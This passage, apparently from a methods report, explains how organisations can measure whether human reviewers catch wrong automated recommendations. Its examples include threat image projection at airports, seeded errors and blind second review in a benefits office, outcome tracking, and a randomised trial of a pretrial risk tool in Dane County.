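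In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected items also did better in the covert tests. Their odds of finding the real item rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in their score on projected items. But the screeners as a group found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. An office that treats its seeded-error score as its detection rate may likewise overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

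One reason could be that some projected images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this may undermine the method. Scores at Buser's airport also rose over the four years, but we can't tell from the data whether the screeners became more skilled or began to recognise the stored images.

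While the images were still hard enough, it took about 100 per screener to tell good screeners from poor ones with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the period. A caseworker who handles 100 files a month, three of them seeded, would need almost three years to reach even 100 seeded files.

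Projection might also improve detection, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and real bombs are extremely rare. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that projection measures performance. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes a plan to examine the question for the US Federal Aviation Administration at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, but contains no results. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without projected images.

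They also had no usable data on false alarms. People who expect more targets tend to report one more readily, so projection could also lead screeners to stop more harmless bags. Seeding errors in an office might likewise raise both the detection rate and the false override rate, and both could fall again once the seeding stopped.

### Keeping planted errors away from real families

When an airport tests baggage screeners with a projected image of a knife, the image disappears from the screen and the passenger never hears of it. But if a benefits office plants a recommendation to suspend housing benefit and the caseworker accepts it, a family could lose its rent money. The office should therefore use invented cases or copies of closed ones, with no live payment attached, and have its software block any decision on them.

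An organisation that tests its reviewers with planted recommendations also has to plan for a careful caseworker contacting the family. If the case is copied from a real file, that call would alarm a real person for no reason, so the organisation should replace the contact details and have a colleague answer. It needs a lawful basis for reusing private files and should remove names from them. It should also keep the planted recommendations out of its permanent data, or developers may later train a model on them.

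In urgent work, such as reading emergency scans, a test case takes time away from a patient. A separate test session is safer, but reviewers who know they are taking a test will probably be more careful than usual.

Planting errors also involves deceiving staff. The screeners at the airport Buser studied knew that the system was monitoring them, but not which bags contained projected items. An office can do the same by telling caseworkers that it plants errors and how it uses the results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. An office that did this based on only a few cases would punish some caseworkers for bad luck and might teach others to override anything unusual.

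Reviewers may also come to expect errors only in tests. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fictional threats, projected by the system, may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contained no fictional threat. They recommend frequent covert tests in addition to the projections.

### Testing sound cases too

A test containing only faulty cases would give a perfect score to someone who overrides everything. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, avoids this by pairing a verified case with versions that contain a planted error. Her protocol tests an AI system's judgement, but an office could use the same design to test its human reviewers.

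Lavinda asked ChatGPT to evaluate one correct version of a student's chemistry results and five versions that each contained an error. It detected three of the five errors. It detected the other two after she added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without specifying the problem. When she added the same message to the correct results, the model raised some speculative doubts but kept the right calculation. A general warning can therefore prompt both useful and useless doubts, and only the test with correct results reveals the useless ones.

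One of the errors changed 2.75 millilitres of an ingredient to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT at first accepted the litres and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. It later noticed the wrong unit but kept the same yield, although the correct figure was about 55.5%. An office should likewise record separately whether a reviewer noticed the error and whether the final decision was right. The pilot had six conversations, each run once, and Lavinda scored them herself knowing which were faulty. The pilot illustrates the method but can't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes.

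In the benefits office, half the caseworkers could receive the sound version of a file and half the faulty one. If they override 4 of 50 sound files, the false override rate is 8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 19%, which is too wide to show whether the rate is within the 6.7% limit. The office can get a better estimate from ordinary work, where correct recommendations are plentiful.

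### Deciding a random sample again

In a blind second review, the office draws a random sample of finished cases, and a second reviewer decides each one from the evidence without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the second reviewer's decision differs from the recommendation, a third person decides which was right without knowing which came from the system.

The sample must include cases where the first reviewer agreed with the system. Checking only the overrides would show how many of them were right, but not how many wrong recommendations the reviewer accepted.

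Overrides are usually few, so the office can check all of them and only a sample of the acceptances. Suppose caseworkers override 60 of 1,000 recommendations and accept 940. The office checks all 60 overrides and finds that 40 were right. It also checks a random quarter of the acceptances, 235 cases, and finds 15 errors, which suggests about 60 errors among all 940. The estimated detection rate is 40 out of 100 wrong recommendations, or 40%, and the false override rate is 20 out of 900 correct ones, or about 2%. Because the estimate for the acceptances rests on only 15 errors, the detection rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 50%.

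At 20 minutes each, those 295 second reviews take about 98 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. The method creates no false cases and covers the errors the system really makes, which are large advantages over seeding. If the office checks cases before the decisions take effect, it can also correct the mistakes it finds.

The main source of bias is mistakes by the second reviewers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the first reviewers caught 60 of them. If the second reviewers mistakenly reject 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, 45 correct recommendations will be counted as errors. The first reviewers will have accepted nearly all of those, so their detection rate will appear to be about 41% instead of 60%. The third person is there to remove such mistakes.

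Errors that everyone makes bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If the file doesn't show that a deposit was a loan, both reviewers will probably count it as income, and the office will record a correct acceptance. The office should therefore collect new evidence for a small part of the sample, for example by asking the family about the deposit.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right. To use them, the organisation chooses in advance which outcome to check and how long to wait. It stores each recommendation with the reviewer's decision, then compares both with what happened. This takes little staff time if the records already exist, but a faulty procedure may do harm for months or years before the results are available.

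The largest problem is that the organisation sees the relevant outcome for only some decisions. A judge who releases a defendant can later learn whether that person committed a new crime. If the judge requires cash bail instead, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Benefits decisions have the same problem. An office that counted successful appeals would learn about some wrongful suspensions but almost nothing about wrongful payments, because families who wrongly keep a payment have no reason to appeal. It would also miss wrongly suspended families who were too ill or confused to appeal. Caseworkers could improve their apparent record by suspending fewer families, even if they judged cases no better.

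### Assigning cases at random

An office that introduces a new procedure and compares the results with last year's may mistake a change in its cases for an effect of the procedure. It can avoid this by randomly choosing which cases, or which reviewers, get the new procedure. It should compare the groups as assigned, including reviewers who skipped some of the steps. The office has to run both procedures side by side until it has collected enough cases.

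The main source of bias is that habits carry over. A caseworker who has to list assumptions in half of her cases may start doing so in the other half, which would hide part of the benefit. Assigning whole teams instead of individual cases prevents much of this, but requires many teams.

Random assignment also gets round part of the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how in a study of bail decisions. A judge can make two errors, which are releasing someone who then commits a crime and requiring bail from someone who would not have. Only the first is visible. But random assignment makes the number of defendants who would not have offended about equal in both groups. If one group has ten more releases without a new crime, it must also have about ten fewer cases of unnecessary bail. Therefore

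change in errors = change in releases followed by a crime − change in releases not followed by one.

Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, showing judges a recommendation lowers the number of releases followed by a crime from 150 to 142 and the number of other releases from 600 to 598. The judges make 8 fewer mistaken releases and 2 more mistaken detentions, so total errors fall by 6. The researchers can calculate this change without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

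### A trial with real bail decisions

The researchers used this method on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool, used a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The trial ran for two and a half years, and the court received the PSA for half of the eligible defendants, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

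The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The table draws on the counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, although the tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, although the tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
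| Cash bail in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, but the share of defendants who had to post cash bail hardly changed. The recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong, and there was no clear sign that they helped the judge choose which recommendations to override.

The judge with the tool did no better than the judge without it. The judge did better than the tool alone in at least one respect, because following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. When the outcome was any new crime, the comparison of total errors was inconclusive if an unnecessary bail counted the same as a release followed by a crime, but the unaided judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail counted at least 1.78 times as much. When the outcome was a missed court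 date or a violent crime, the preprint found that the judge made significantly fewer errors than the tool even with equal weights.

If an organisation already uses a system, this modestly supports keeping the reviewer, but it does not support introducing a system to help the reviewer.

An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' behaviour. It reported tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. An overall average could hide such differences, but they can also arise by chance in small subgroups.

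The 2025 results come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result. The judge might also have learned what the tool tends to recommend from the cases with a recommendation and applied that in the others, which would make the two groups more alike. The finding still fits other research on courts. Dyevre (2026) reviews that research in *Man and Machine* and finds that such tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all.

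### Judging a review form

Suppose the benefits office introduces a form on which caseworkers record the claims they checked, the assumptions, the categories and the rejected alternatives. After a month, they have completed 98% of the fields. They have complied, but they could have pasted the same four sentences into every file.

To find out whether the form helps, the office could randomly assign caseworkers to the new form or the old one and give both groups the same mix of seeded errors and sound cases. A third group could be told to reread the documents for about as long as the new form takes. If that group did as well as the group using the new form, the extra reading would probably explain the benefit, and the office could drop the fields.

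The office has to measure both the detection rate and the false override rate. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and the form raises the detection rate from 60% to 70%, caseworkers catch 10 more errors per 1,000 cases. If the form also raises the false override rate from 2% to 3%, they introduce 9 new errors, so the extra work leaves only one fewer error per 1,000 cases. Detecting that one-point rise reliably would take about 3,800 correct recommendations under each form. A small office can't run such a trial alone, but several offices that use the same system could pool their cases.

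The written answers can still be useful if someone scores them against the truth. With a seeded error, the scorer knows the fault and can check whether the caseworker named it. If 21 of 30 overrides name the planted fault and 9 give some other reason, those nine still count as detections, but the caseworkers may have been lucky, and the same false reason could lead them to override a correct recommendation. A caseworker might also write down the fault and accept the recommendation anyway, which would suggest that pressure or the rules, rather than inattention, prevented an override. The scorer should not see the caseworker's decision, because a reason looks better to someone who knows it led to the right answer.

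Two experiments described earlier come close to testing whether better reasons go with better decisions. The study of assumption prompts scored written feedback against planted errors, but its results contradict each other. In the trial with British intelligence analysts, those trained in ACH weighed the evidence better in their worksheets but were not right more often. A manager who graded the worksheets would have seen an improvement that the analysts' answers did not show.
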